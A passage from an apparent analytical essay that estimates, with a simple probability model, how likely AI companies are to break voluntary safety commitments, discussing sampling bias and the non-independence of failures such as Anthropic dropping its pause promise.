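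That figure is very uncertain. Given these results, the probability that *p* is below any value *x* is *x*⁴. The middle 95% of the distribution therefore runs from the fourth root of 0.025 to the fourth root of 0.975, or from about 40% to 99%. The three failures are consistent with anything from most promises holding to almost none holding.

This calculation also assumes that the three promises are a fair sample, but they attracted attention because they failed. If AI companies had faced similar pressure on ten comparable promises and kept the other seven, the estimate would fall to 4/12, or 33%, with an interval from about 11% to 61%. Nobody appears to have counted all the promises that companies kept. Williams and Freund note, for example, that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections when it dropped the promise to pause.

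The failures may not be independent either. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If one company weakening its commitments makes others more likely to do the same, several broken promises provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, and the interval should be even wider.
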